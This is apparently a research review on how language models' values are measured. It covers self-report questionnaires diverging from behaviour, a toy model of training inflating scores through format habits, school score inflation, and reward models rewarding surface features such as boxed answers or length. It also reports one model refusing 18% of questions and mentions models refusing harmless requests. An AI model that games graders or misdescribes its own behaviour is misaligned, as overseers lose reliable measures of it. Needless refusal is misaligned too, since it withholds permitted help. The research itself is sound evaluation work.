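The model-by-outcome part contains the differences between models that appear on every instrument. For example, one model may favour human oversight more than another does, whichever instrument the researcher uses. The three-way part contains the differences that change with the instrument. The ratio was 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028), or 0.876 when calculated from unrounded values.

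Some instrument dependence would appear even if all five instruments measured the same thing, because each is noisy. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had a single set of preferences that determined its answers to all five. Instrument dependence averaged 0.278 in these simulations. It was below 0.365 in 95% of them and never exceeded 0.442, so chance cannot explain the observed figure. Dropping any one instrument or model left the observed figure between 0.784 and 0.934.

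The 88% is a share of the variance that concerns differences between models' preferences. That variance is only about a fifth of the total, so the instrument does not account for 88% of a score. The rest of the total comes from outcomes that all models tend to favour, shifts in this shared order from one instrument to another, and variation between repeated answers. The shifts alone make up 30% of the total, so even the preferences that models share depend on the instrument.

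Hung also had to exclude three of the eight models because the analysis required complete data and theirs had gaps. Hermes 3.1 often ran past the length limit and gave a usable answer only 37% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the questions, and every exchange rate it gave that could be scored was zero. Llama 3.1 had fewer gaps. The five remaining models had similar preferences overall, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, which left few stable differences between them for the instruments to measure consistently. A more varied group might have produced a lower figure.

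Choosing between two outcomes and predicting that choice gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99), and the two instruments with rising costs also agreed well (0.86). But the choices were uncorrelated with the costs that models would accept when these were given in numbers (0.01), and had a slightly negative correlation with them when they were given in words (−0.29). Hung can't entirely rule out that the negative correlation comes from one scale being reversed, but this would not affect the figure of 0.01. If a developer trained a model on choices, its predictions of those choices would therefore provide almost no independent check.

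Agreement between the instruments varied widely by outcome. For human oversight, the generalizability coefficient over all five instruments was 0.89, so models that favoured it more with one instrument generally did so with the others. The coefficient was 0.77 for accepting criticism and 0.75 for the properties of a successor model. For four outcomes, including memory across conversations and the deletion of a model's weights, it was zero. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five models, but they suggest that a developer should test each value separately, since a respectable average can include values that the instruments don't measure at all.

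### Ratings, choices and free answers

Chetvergov and colleagues compared three kinds of answer to the same 5,144 situations. The model rated each possible response on its own, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote an answer without seeing any of them. These answers can diverge widely. In one example, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, preferred a different response in every direct comparison, and wrote its own answer about legal options and safety.

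Ratings generally predicted choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was positive in all 17 configurations with enough data and in all four collections of situations. Ten of the 17 also passed stricter checks the researchers had set in advance. Most of the 18 configurations without enough data were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions and often gave no usable answer.

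The researchers also computed a profile of Schwartz's ten values from each kind of answer. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Between the Portrait Values Questionnaire and free answers, it was only 0.04. Benevolence ranked near the top in both ratings and free answers, but self-direction and conformity ranked highest when the models had to choose.

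The lower correlations may partly reflect the graders that identify values in free text. Chetvergov and colleagues tried five graders, some of which gave considerably different results for the same answers. One found no value at all in almost half of the answers, while another found several in nearly every one. Even human annotators agreed only moderately. No configuration had enough usable value labels in all four collections, so the researchers treat these profile correlations as exploratory. A correlation of 0.43 could therefore come from a model whose values are fairly consistent and a grader that measures them badly.

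Song and colleagues measured models' values without graders, using the probabilities that models assign to answers. They took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible answers. Earlier research had shown which answers appeal to benevolent people, by having participants complete a values questionnaire and rate how close each answer was to their own thinking. A model's generation score for benevolence depends on the probability it assigns to those answers. Across eight open models, two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the generation scores were only 0.31 and 0.28.

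People's questionnaire profiles did predict which answers they would identify with, so the two methods measure at least partly related things. But in the generation scores, answers linked to the same value had probabilities no more alike than those of answers grouped at random. Song and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires make models look more consistent than they are. The generation scores may also be too noisy to correlate strongly with anything.

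### Self-descriptions and behaviour

The effects of instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, help decide between these explanations. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. Questionnaire scores for prosocial values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The corresponding generation scores rose in 7 and fell in 5, about what chance would produce.

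Instruction tuning changed the generation scores in much the same way in all four models, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. The average similarity between models was 0.78, on a measure where 1 means the same pattern of change and 0 means no relation. Within each model, however, the similarity between changes in the questionnaire and generation scores was −0.10. Instruction tuning evidently affected both, but a developer who looked only at the questionnaire would have been wrong about which values had become stronger.

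Li and colleagues found a similar split between choices and explanations in two Qwen3.5 models. Post-training hardly changed how often the models put the person or animal first. The rate rose from 28% to 32% in the smaller model and from 33% to 37% in the larger one, and both increases were within the range of chance. But the share of justifications for this choice that cited a general rule about protecting the living rose from 33% to 79% in the smaller model and from 52% to 86% in the larger one.

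Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-ratings with behaviour more directly in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a personality questionnaire, a self-control questionnaire and a set of behavioural tasks. In one task, the model turns over cards that may bring a reward or a penalty. Another tests whether the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

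This comparison tests whether traits influence a model's behaviour in the same direction as in humans, but a trait could have a reliable influence in a different direction. Far more links were significant than the 5% expected by chance, so the self-ratings may carry some information. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the human direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68% and 64%, although neither figure was clearly above chance. The connection may grow stronger in more capable models, but one clear exception among 12 models is weak evidence of a trend.

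The same researchers also used instructions to change the models' self-ratings. Telling models to adopt an agreeable personality strongly raised self-rated agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on whether they gave in to a user's opinion. Telling them to show self-control raised self-rated self-control but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card task. Song and colleagues saw much the same with demographic personas. When they told models to answer as an older or a right-wing person, the questionnaire answers shifted roughly the way real people's answers differ between such groups, but the generation scores did not.

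Questionnaires designed for people may cover the wrong things. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about typical behaviours of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five highly reliable dimensions: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 free-form answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same dimensions.

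The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09. This is far below the 0.55 to 0.78 that even a perfect self-description would have reached, given the noise in the human ratings. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. People and language-model judges largely agreed about which models were cautious (0.63), but the models' self-descriptions had a slightly negative correlation with the human ratings (−0.14). Only verbosity had a sizeable correlation (0.40), and with 25 models even this could be chance.

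Contreras also found that the format of the self-description mattered. Some items were direct statements, and others described a scenario with four possible reactions. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated (correlation −0.07), even though both kinds were about the same behaviours.

The choice of judge can hide the gap between how a model describes itself and how it behaves. For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. This is a single comparison and needs replication. If it holds up, a developer who checks a model's self-ratings against another language model's ratings could find agreement that human raters would not confirm.

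These studies mostly concern personality and style, but the results for values are similar. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write everyday scenarios in which people with different values would act differently. In one, a spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home. The models' answers to survey questions about values correlated only weakly with their ratings of the actions, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The survey answers may predict behaviour even less well, because the models only rated the actions and did not take them.

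### Which changes matter most

The correlations from these studies span almost the whole range from 0 to 1:

| Measures compared | Correlation | Calculated across | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and prediction of that choice | 0.99 | Outcomes | Hung |
| Rising cost in numbers and in words | 0.86 | Outcomes | Hung |
| Two versions of a values questionnaire | 0.74 | Values | Song and colleagues |
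| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | Values | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 | Values | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Questionnaire and generation scores | 0.31 | Values | Song and colleagues |
| Self-description and human ratings of behaviour | 0.09 | Models | Contreras |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 | Values | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Choice and rising cost in numbers | 0.01 | Outcomes | Hung |

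Correlations across values or outcomes show whether priorities keep the same order. Correlations across models show whether a model that scores higher than another on one measure also scores higher on a second. The latter are closer to what a developer needs when comparing checkpoints, and the evidence that models keep their order is particularly weak. The figure of 0.09 concerns style more than values, but Andric's correlation of 0.36 between self-rated and chosen altruism was not high either.

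Measured values differ most when the model has to do a different task, such as writing an answer instead of rating one, or making a sacrifice instead of stating a preference. The result for choices and sacrifices shows that two measures can be unrelated even when both use hypothetical questions and short answers. Small changes matter most when they alter which answers are possible, as offering a neutral option does, or how the model arrives at an answer, as asking for reasons first does. The order of the options also affects choices, but the effect is mostly modest and easy to average out.

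Self-ratings on questionnaires were the least consistent across methods. They agree well with one another, which makes them look trustworthy, but poorly with almost every other measure. Ratings of specific responses did better, since they predicted choices in the same situations across four collections. Preferences about human oversight were consistent across all five of Hung's instruments, though none of these measured actual behaviour. No benevolence score in these studies has shown comparable agreement across self-ratings, choices and free answers.

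## How can training raise a score without changing the value behind it?

Training can raise a benevolence score by changing the model's disposition or by changing habits specific to one format, such as giving high ratings in questionnaires. The share of the gain from each depends mainly on how easily each one changes and how many formats the training uses. A small mathematical model makes this precise.

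### A toy model of training

Suppose training changes a model's score in format j by

d + a_j

The developer rewards the average score over n formats, so training maximises d + Σa_j/n. Here d is the change in disposition, which affects the score in every format equally, and a_j is the change in a habit that affects only the score in format j.

A training run can change a model only so much. It has a limited number of steps, and many methods penalise the model for drifting far from its original version. The toy model represents this limit as a budget:

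d²/(2k_d) + Σa_j²/(2k_a) = 1

Because the changes are squared, larger changes use up disproportionately more of the budget. The constants k_d and k_a represent how easily the disposition and the habits change. With k_d = 0.2 and k_a = 1.8, changing a habit uses one ninth as much of the budget as changing the disposition by the same amount.

With a single format, the measured gain is d + a. A little more of either adds the same amount to the score, so the best split is the one where it also costs the same. A little more disposition costs d/k_d per unit, and a little more habit costs a/k_a per unit. Setting d/0.2 equal to a/1.8 gives a = 9d, and the budget becomes

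d²/0.4 + (9d)²/3.6 = 25d² = 1

so d = 0.2 and a = 1.8. The score rises by 2.0, of which 0.2 is disposition.

With nine formats, training has to change nine habits to get the same effect on the average. They are all equally easy to change, so the cheapest way to raise their average by a is to raise each of them by a. A little more habit now costs 9a/k_a per unit. Setting d/0.2 equal to 9a/1.8 gives a = d, and the budget becomes

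d²/0.4 + 9d²/3.6 = 5d² = 1

so d and a are both about 0.447. The score rises by 0.89, of which 0.45 is disposition.

The same steps work for any number of formats. The measured gain is √(2(k_d + k_a/n)), and the disposition's share of it is k_d/(k_d + k_a/n):

| Formats in training | Measured gain | Change in disposition | Disposition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.32 | 25% |
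| 9 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 81 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 90% |

A developer who looked only at the measured gain would choose to train on one format, although training on nine changes the disposition more than twice as much. The difference would show up in a reserved format, one kept out of training and out of all choices between models. No habit has changed in that format, so the score there would rise by 0.20 after training on one format and by 0.45 after training on nine.

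### What the toy model assumes

The nine-to-one ratio is an illustration, not an estimate. If dispositions were easier to change than habits and the two constants were swapped, 90% of the gain from a single format would already come from disposition. The evidence on instruction tuning suggests that habits are often easier to change. In the models that Song and colleagues compared, instruction tuning almost always raised prosocial questionnaire scores but did not consistently raise generation scores.

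In the toy model, each format also has its own habit. Nine paraphrases of a questionnaire would probably share one, because a model that learns to give high ratings can do so under any wording. If all nine have exactly the same habit, they count as a single format, and the disposition's share stays at 10%. Nine formats in three families, with one habit per family, give the same result as three formats. How different the formats are therefore matters more than how many there are. Hung's choices and predictions of choices agreed almost perfectly with each other but not with the trade-offs that models would accept, so choices and predictions might count as little more than one training format.

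Assuming a fixed budget is another simplification, because a developer may keep training until the score reaches a target. A measured gain of 2.0 from nine formats would require five times the budget, and the disposition would then change by 1.0. The shares would stay the same, but the model would move further from its original version, which increases the risk of side effects.

Real scales also have a maximum. A model that has learned to answer 6 to every benevolence item already gets the full reward, so further training on those items can't reward it for becoming more benevolent. Because this habit is easy to learn, the model can reach the maximum before its disposition has changed much.

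The toy model also assumes that the disposition and the habits change independently. Practice at giving considerate answers might make a model more considerate in general, or a habit learned for one format might spread and do harm elsewhere. We can only find out how often either happens by running training experiments.

### Why a score can lose its invariance

Invariance can hold for every existing model and still fail for one trained on the score. In a large group of models, dispositions might have a standard deviation of 1, while habits in any one format have a standard deviation of only 0.3. Scores in two formats would then correlate at 1/(1 + 0.09), or 0.92, which most researchers would consider excellent. A model that scored 2.0 above average in one format would typically have a disposition about 1.8 above average.

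If an average model from this group is trained on one format, as in the toy model, its score also ends up 2.0 above average, but with a disposition of 0.2 and a habit of 1.8. That habit is six standard deviations from the average, so the original group almost certainly contained no model with one like it. The trained model is a new group in Meredith's sense, so the earlier result doesn't apply to it.

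Retesting after training helps only if the test includes a format held out of training. In the toy model, half of the gain from training on nine formats comes from habit rather than a change in the value. The nine scores still agree perfectly with one another, so their agreement doesn't prove invariance.

### Score inflation in schools

Schools have faced this problem for decades. When officials judge schools by a test, teachers prepare students for it, and scores can rise faster than knowledge of the subject. Education researchers call this score inflation.

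In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third graders in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to a similar one. The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one academic month.

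In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. The median dropped to 3.7 when the new test arrived, but by 1990 schools were preparing for that test and the median had recovered to 4.3. That year, the researchers again gave the old test, which schools had stopped preparing for, to 840 students in 36 schools. The median school scored only 3.83, four months lower than in 1986. This doesn't necessarily mean that students knew less mathematics than in 1986, because the 1986 score was probably somewhat inflated too.

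The comparison is cleaner for students who took both tests in 1990. Their median mathematics score was at the 67th national percentile on the new test. On the old test, it was 16 percentile points and seven academic months lower, after an adjustment for the tests' different norms.

The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the district's but used other kinds of questions, including open-ended ones. Because such questions may be harder, they first calibrated the new test in two other districts, one where testing had low stakes and one that didn't use the same commercial test. After this calibration, students still scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test than on the district's test in mathematics, and 7 points lower in reading.

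Students may try less hard on a test that doesn't count. To check for this, Koretz and colleagues gave a separate sample of students a parallel form of the district's test, with the same format but different questions. Scores on the two forms differed by no more than one academic month or two percentile points, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. But the parallel form also didn't show the inflation that the other tests revealed, so checks that use new questions in a familiar format can miss inflation.

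The results for reading were less consistent. The median school had lost about four months on the old reading test since 1986, but in 1990 it did about equally well on the old and new tests. *Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, a critique of this research, objects that the evidence linking high stakes to inflation is thin, and that this study used an unidentified district and unidentified tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts saw the study as politically risky, so outsiders can't check the data.

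Later studies used publicly identified tests. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the state test, which affected graduation and teachers' evaluations, with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no such consequences. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the student group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. Some of the progress in Texas was real, however. Fourth-grade NAEP mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over a slightly earlier period, well above the national trend, although the gains on the state test were larger.

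More recent data suggest that the typical discrepancy is modest. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared two-year trends in state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024. State scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. After correction for measurement error, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.74 to 0.83. A large gain on a state test is therefore good evidence of some gain on NAEP, even if it overstates the amount. Inflation may not explain the whole difference, since the tests also cover somewhat different material.

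Koretz told Education Week (2008) that scores can be inflated only if the test's content, format, style or scoring is at least somewhat predictable, and that it usually is. The Texas test had new questions every year, but they closely resembled the previous year's. Scores can also be inflated on a test that measures the right material. Koretz counted Kentucky's testing programme among the most serious cases, although the state had designed it around its own teaching standards. Kentucky teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996) attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

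These results changed what researchers expect from a test. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, argue that traditional validation is inadequate when the stakes are high, and that gains must be validated separately. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains*, explored one way to do this. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able students from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. They examined how DIF changed on NAEP's eighth-grade mathematics test between 1990 and 2000, in five states with high gains and five with low gains. The same approach could compare a model's checkpoints on a set of items that includes some from reserved formats.

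Scores are easier to inflate in model training than in schools. Teachers know only roughly what will raise next year's scores, while a model in reinforcement learning gets a score for every answer and can be rewarded thousands of times for a trick that raises the score. But a developer can also change the format from one training example to the next, which a state can hardly do with an annual exam.

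### The second route: the grader

Varying the question doesn't help if the same grader marks every answer and has a bias. Let b be a habit that the grader rewards in every format, such as writing long answers. The score then changes by d + b + a_j. Because b counts in full in every format, it doesn't become less rewarding as the developer adds more of them. The disposition's share of the gain is

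k_d/(k_d + k_b + k_a/n)

where k_b stands for how easily the habit changes. If it is as easy to change as the disposition, the share can never exceed half, however many formats the developer uses. If it is as easy to change as the format habits, the limit is 10%. A reserved format doesn't reveal this problem if the same grader scores it. The check also needs a grader that doesn't share the bias.

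The reward models that developers use as graders can give very different scores after changes that shouldn't matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ten leading reward models scored the better of two answers higher on a standard benchmark. It then altered the texts in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing them, introducing typos or putting quotation marks around them. Accuracy often fell substantially, in some cases below the 50% expected from guessing. The worst results mostly came from deliberately misleading changes, but natural ones like paraphrasing also lowered accuracy.

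In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the better answer always put its result in a box, and the worse answer always put it under a heading. One of the researchers' changes swapped the two layouts, and the graders' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The graders had evidently relied partly on the box. A language model trained with such a grader could earn some of its reward by putting its results in boxes.

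Of the seven reward models that score each answer separately, the most accurate on the original benchmark was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes mostly preserved the ranking of the answers but shifted their scores considerably, which could make reinforcement learning unstable.

Wu and colleagues also tried a repair. They had a language model paraphrase every answer in the training data, and then trained a reward model to predict human ratings while giving each answer and its paraphrase similar scores:

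loss = (R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))²

Here s is the human rating, R(y) is the reward model's score for the original answer, and R(y′) is its score for the paraphrase. The constant α, which they set to 10, determines how heavily disagreement between the two scores counts. The table gives accuracy in percent for a standard reward model and the repaired one:

| Type of prompt | Original texts: standard | Original texts: repaired | Altered texts: standard | Altered texts: repaired |
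|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The repair lowered accuracy somewhat on the original texts but raised it on altered texts in three of the four categories, even though most of the alterations were not paraphrases. The exception was safety, the category closest to values, where the gap between original and altered texts shrank only because accuracy on the original texts fell further. The researchers suspect this happened because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. A developer who applies this repair to a value grader should therefore include examples of that value in the training data.

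The repaired reward model also led to better answers when the researchers used it to pick the best of 64 responses, or fine-tuned a model on the responses it picked. A language-model judge preferred these answers to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. However, the same model had written the paraphrases, so its preferences may have influenced both the paraphrases and the judgments.

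Graders' choices can also depend on an answer's style rather than its values. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models and four language models acting as judges on generated pairs of answers that differed in values, such as traditional or secular, and in style, such as long or short. Without information about the user, the graders leaned towards secular values and long, confident answers. With a full description of a user's values and preferred style, even the best grader picked the right answer less than 75% of the time. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the preferred style, the graders tended to choose the one that matched the style. Training against such a grader could make a model sound confident more readily than it changes the values in the model's answers.

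Some biases come from the language model that a developer turns into a grader. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of the one-word questions from the 2025 study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues, and analyzed the results with established lists of words about agency, such as success and ability, and about communion, such as love and family. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The ten highest-scoring answers in the Gemma group included on average five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama group.

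The same difference was present in the original language models, before any training on human preferences. Christian and colleagues tested whether such training removes it by training reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped closing. In further runs, roughly 100,000 pairs or more largely removed it. That wasn't enough for reward models from a third family, Qwen, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Two reward models from another research group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method preserves more of the original language model.

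One-word answers are a narrow test, and the study didn't train any language models with these graders. But language models seem to show a similar pattern. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who followed value trade-offs in language models through training on human preferences. The choice of base model also had a lasting effect there, and the gaps narrowed but didn't close.

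This matters for a benevolence score because communion is close to benevolence, while agency has more in common with achievement. Two developers with the same human ratings could reward somewhat different values because one started from Llama and the other from Gemma. The base model also matters when choosing a second grader to check the first. If both graders come from the same base model, they may share its bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that a gain is real.

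## What happened when models were trained on value questionnaires?

The toy model does not show how much of a real gain comes from disposition and how much from habit. In the most direct experiment on this, Nie and colleagues trained models on questionnaire ratings alone and then tested them on other tasks.

The researchers' 16,000 training examples ask for ratings of 594 sentences that each express one of Schwartz's ten values. One sentence for achievement is "I am always eager to set high standards and work diligently to meet them." They lowered one value at a time by setting its ratings to 1 and keeping the model's original ratings for the other nine. They did this for every value in three models (Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B), which produced 30 trained versions.

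They also trained a control version of each model on the same prompts with all the original ratings. Fine-tuning on thousands of rating questions might change a model's behaviour whatever the ratings are, and comparing each trained version with the control removes that effect.

On descriptions that the models hadn't seen, ratings of the lowered value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon3, 2.39 in Llama 3.1 and 2.57 in Qwen3, about half the distance from 6 to 1. The effect of training therefore extended beyond the descriptions used in it. But the test used the same kind of rating questions as the training, so it doesn't show whether the effect extends to other formats.

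### Verdicts on everyday disputes

The main test of transfer used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdicts that people strongly or weakly committed to that value would probably give. In one post, somebody who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. GPT-4o labelled the value as security, and somebody who cares a lot about security would probably side with the poster. Two people checked 290 of these labels and found them mostly reasonable, giving average marks of 4.1 out of 5 for the value and 4.4 for the verdicts.

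The trained model and the control each assign probabilities to three verdicts: the poster was in the wrong, was not in the wrong, or neither. Nie and colleagues then calculate

gain = Δp(weak) − Δp(strong) + 0.5 × Δp(third)

where Δp is the trained model's probability minus the control's, "weak" is the verdict that fits a weak commitment to the value, "strong" is the one that fits a strong commitment, and "third" is the remaining verdict. Suppose the control gives 60% to the "strong" verdict and 30% to the "weak" one, and training changes these to 50% and 40%. The gain is 0.10 + 0.10, or 20%, although only ten percentage points of probability have moved.

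The average gain was 5.1% in Falcon3, 10.6% in Llama 3.1 and 18.5% in Qwen3. If all the probability moved directly from one verdict to the other, this would be about 3, 5 and 9 percentage points. The averages cover seven values, because the other three had too few posts:

| Lowered value | Average drop in rating, three models | Gain in Falcon3 (%) | Gain in Llama 3.1 (%) | Gain in Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
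| Achievement | 2.97 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 2.94 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Self-direction | 2.39 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Universalism | 3.07 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Benevolence | 3.23 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | 1.64 | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | 2.44 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Five values had significant gains in all three models, while power had a significant gain only in Llama 3.1. Security accounts for more than half of Qwen3's average gain, which would be 9.5% without it.

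Conformity didn't transfer in any model. Its ratings fell about as much as those for self-direction, so a developer looking only at the questionnaire would have judged the two experiments equally successful. Benevolence had the largest drop in ratings but only modest gains in the disputes.

The smallest gains depend on how the verdicts are scored. When Nie and colleagues gave the third verdict no weight, the averages changed little. But Falcon3's gain for universalism shrank from 3.6% to 0.9%, which could be chance, and its result for conformity rose from −3.6% to 1.7%.

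The training method also mattered. The versions trained with DPO on pairs of opposing descriptions had average gains of 1.1%, −3.6% and 0.3%. Steering the models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations had little effect, with average gains between −0.8% and 1.2%. Training on bare numbers therefore changed the verdicts more than training on sentences about the value, at least with these settings.

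### Raising a value instead of lowering it

Most developers would want to raise a value such as benevolence. Nie and colleagues also tested raising values, by changing the target ratings to 6. Across all ten values, this moved the verdicts in the intended direction by 0.6% in Falcon3, 3.6% in Llama 3.1 and 2.1% in Qwen3. Lowering values moved them by 5.0%, 10.5% and 18.3%. For raising benevolence, the figures were 1.4%, 5.3% and 0.7%, though the Qwen3 result could be chance. In Qwen3, raising security or universalism moved the verdicts slightly in the wrong direction.

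A likely reason is that the models already rated most values highly. If a model normally rates a description 5, training it to answer 6 changes the rating by one point, while training it to answer 1 changes it by four. The experiment is therefore better evidence that questionnaire training can weaken a value than that it can strengthen one.

### The wording of the descriptions

Nie and colleagues suspected that conformity failed to transfer because of how its descriptions were worded. About 75% of them contained words of restraint or compliance, such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20% contained action words, such as "choose", "support" or "improve". Descriptions of most other values tended to use action words.

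To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity descriptions as things that the speaker actively does. They also had it rewrite three values that had transferred well in a more passive style. For example, "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me" became a statement that clear personal goals are important. The instructions were to preserve the value and the general meaning. The researchers then repeated the training with the new descriptions:

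| Value | New wording | Gain in Falcon3 (%) | Gain in Llama 3.1 (%) | Gain in Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | More active | −3.6 → 3.6 | −2.4 → 2.8 | −3.0 → 2.0 |
| Benevolence | More passive | 3.5 → −0.6 | 9.0 → 1.3 | 14.0 → 10.4 |
| Universalism | More passive | 3.6 → −0.2 | 8.2 → 2.2 | 14.6 → −11.8 |

The third value, self-direction, also transferred less in every model after the passive rewrite. In Qwen3, its gain fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

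The conformity result has another possible explanation. Following rules is a large part of what conformity means, so a rewrite that avoids the language of rules may describe a slightly different value. This explanation fits the passive rewrites less well, since a sentence about the importance of helping others still expresses benevolence. The passive rewrites plausibly had an effect because the disputes are about what somebody did, and active descriptions are closer to that.

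In this experiment, training on a different set of descriptions could turn a gain into a loss. By the definition of invariance, the choice of set should make little difference, because wording is part of the format. Earlier experiments showed that wording affects a model's answers, and this one shows that it also affects what the model learns in training.

### Text games

Disputes call for judgments about other people's actions. To test whether the models' own choices changed, Nie and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games. The model reads each scene and picks a numbered action, while the benchmark records its points, pursuit of power and ethical violations. The model is instructed to complete a list of achievements and earn as many points as possible.

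They tested only achievement and power. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, by 7.3 points in Qwen3, 3.1 in Llama 3.1 and 9.6 in Falcon3. The total for ethical violations also fell, though by only 0.5 in Llama 3.1. Lowering power had mixed effects. The game score rose by 6.6 in Qwen3 and fell in the other two models. The power-seeking score stayed the same in Qwen3, fell by 1.7 in Falcon3 and rose by 5.5 in Llama 3.1.

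Worse play could reflect lost ability rather than lower ambition. The 30 trained versions scored one to two percentage points lower on average than the original models on the MMLU knowledge test. The games, like the questionnaire, also require a single number as an answer, so a habit of writing 1 could have influenced the choice of action. However, under either explanation we would expect similar results for the achievement and power versions, and Qwen3's score fell for one and rose for the other.

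Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the questionnaire matches the games. Their achievement descriptions are about reaching goals, which the games reward. Their power descriptions mostly concern legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games record power-seeking and the harm it causes. A developer who trained Llama 3.1 to rate power lower, expecting it to seek less power, would have been wrong.

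### Training on first-person reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the procedure in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, training on short texts and testing with a questionnaire. They studied beliefs about oneself, not values, but the question of transfer is the same. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes what people feel, notice and do in many situations.

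GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, to express each of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. The researchers trained ten open models on one belief at a time. They tested the models with a questionnaire that describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, one per belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. The share of replies matching the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the level expected by chance, to between 31% and 41% on kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, such as what the person does next or why the event happened. Training on emotionally neutral reactions did not have this effect.

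During training, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed this prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the shift shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size, depending on the model and the prompt. In most cases, more than half of the shift remained.

The size of the shift also depended on how the training text was presented. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the model learned the sentences as its own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models.

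Wu and colleagues then compared models trained on opposite beliefs on 17 measures of behaviour, using five sets of trained models. Two of their predictions held in all five sets. The "worthless" models were less inclined to voice their own needs than the "worthy" ones, and the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" more often than the "capable" ones. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. The phrase "I don't know" occurs in only 4 of the 343 reactions for that belief, so imitation is unlikely to explain the difference.

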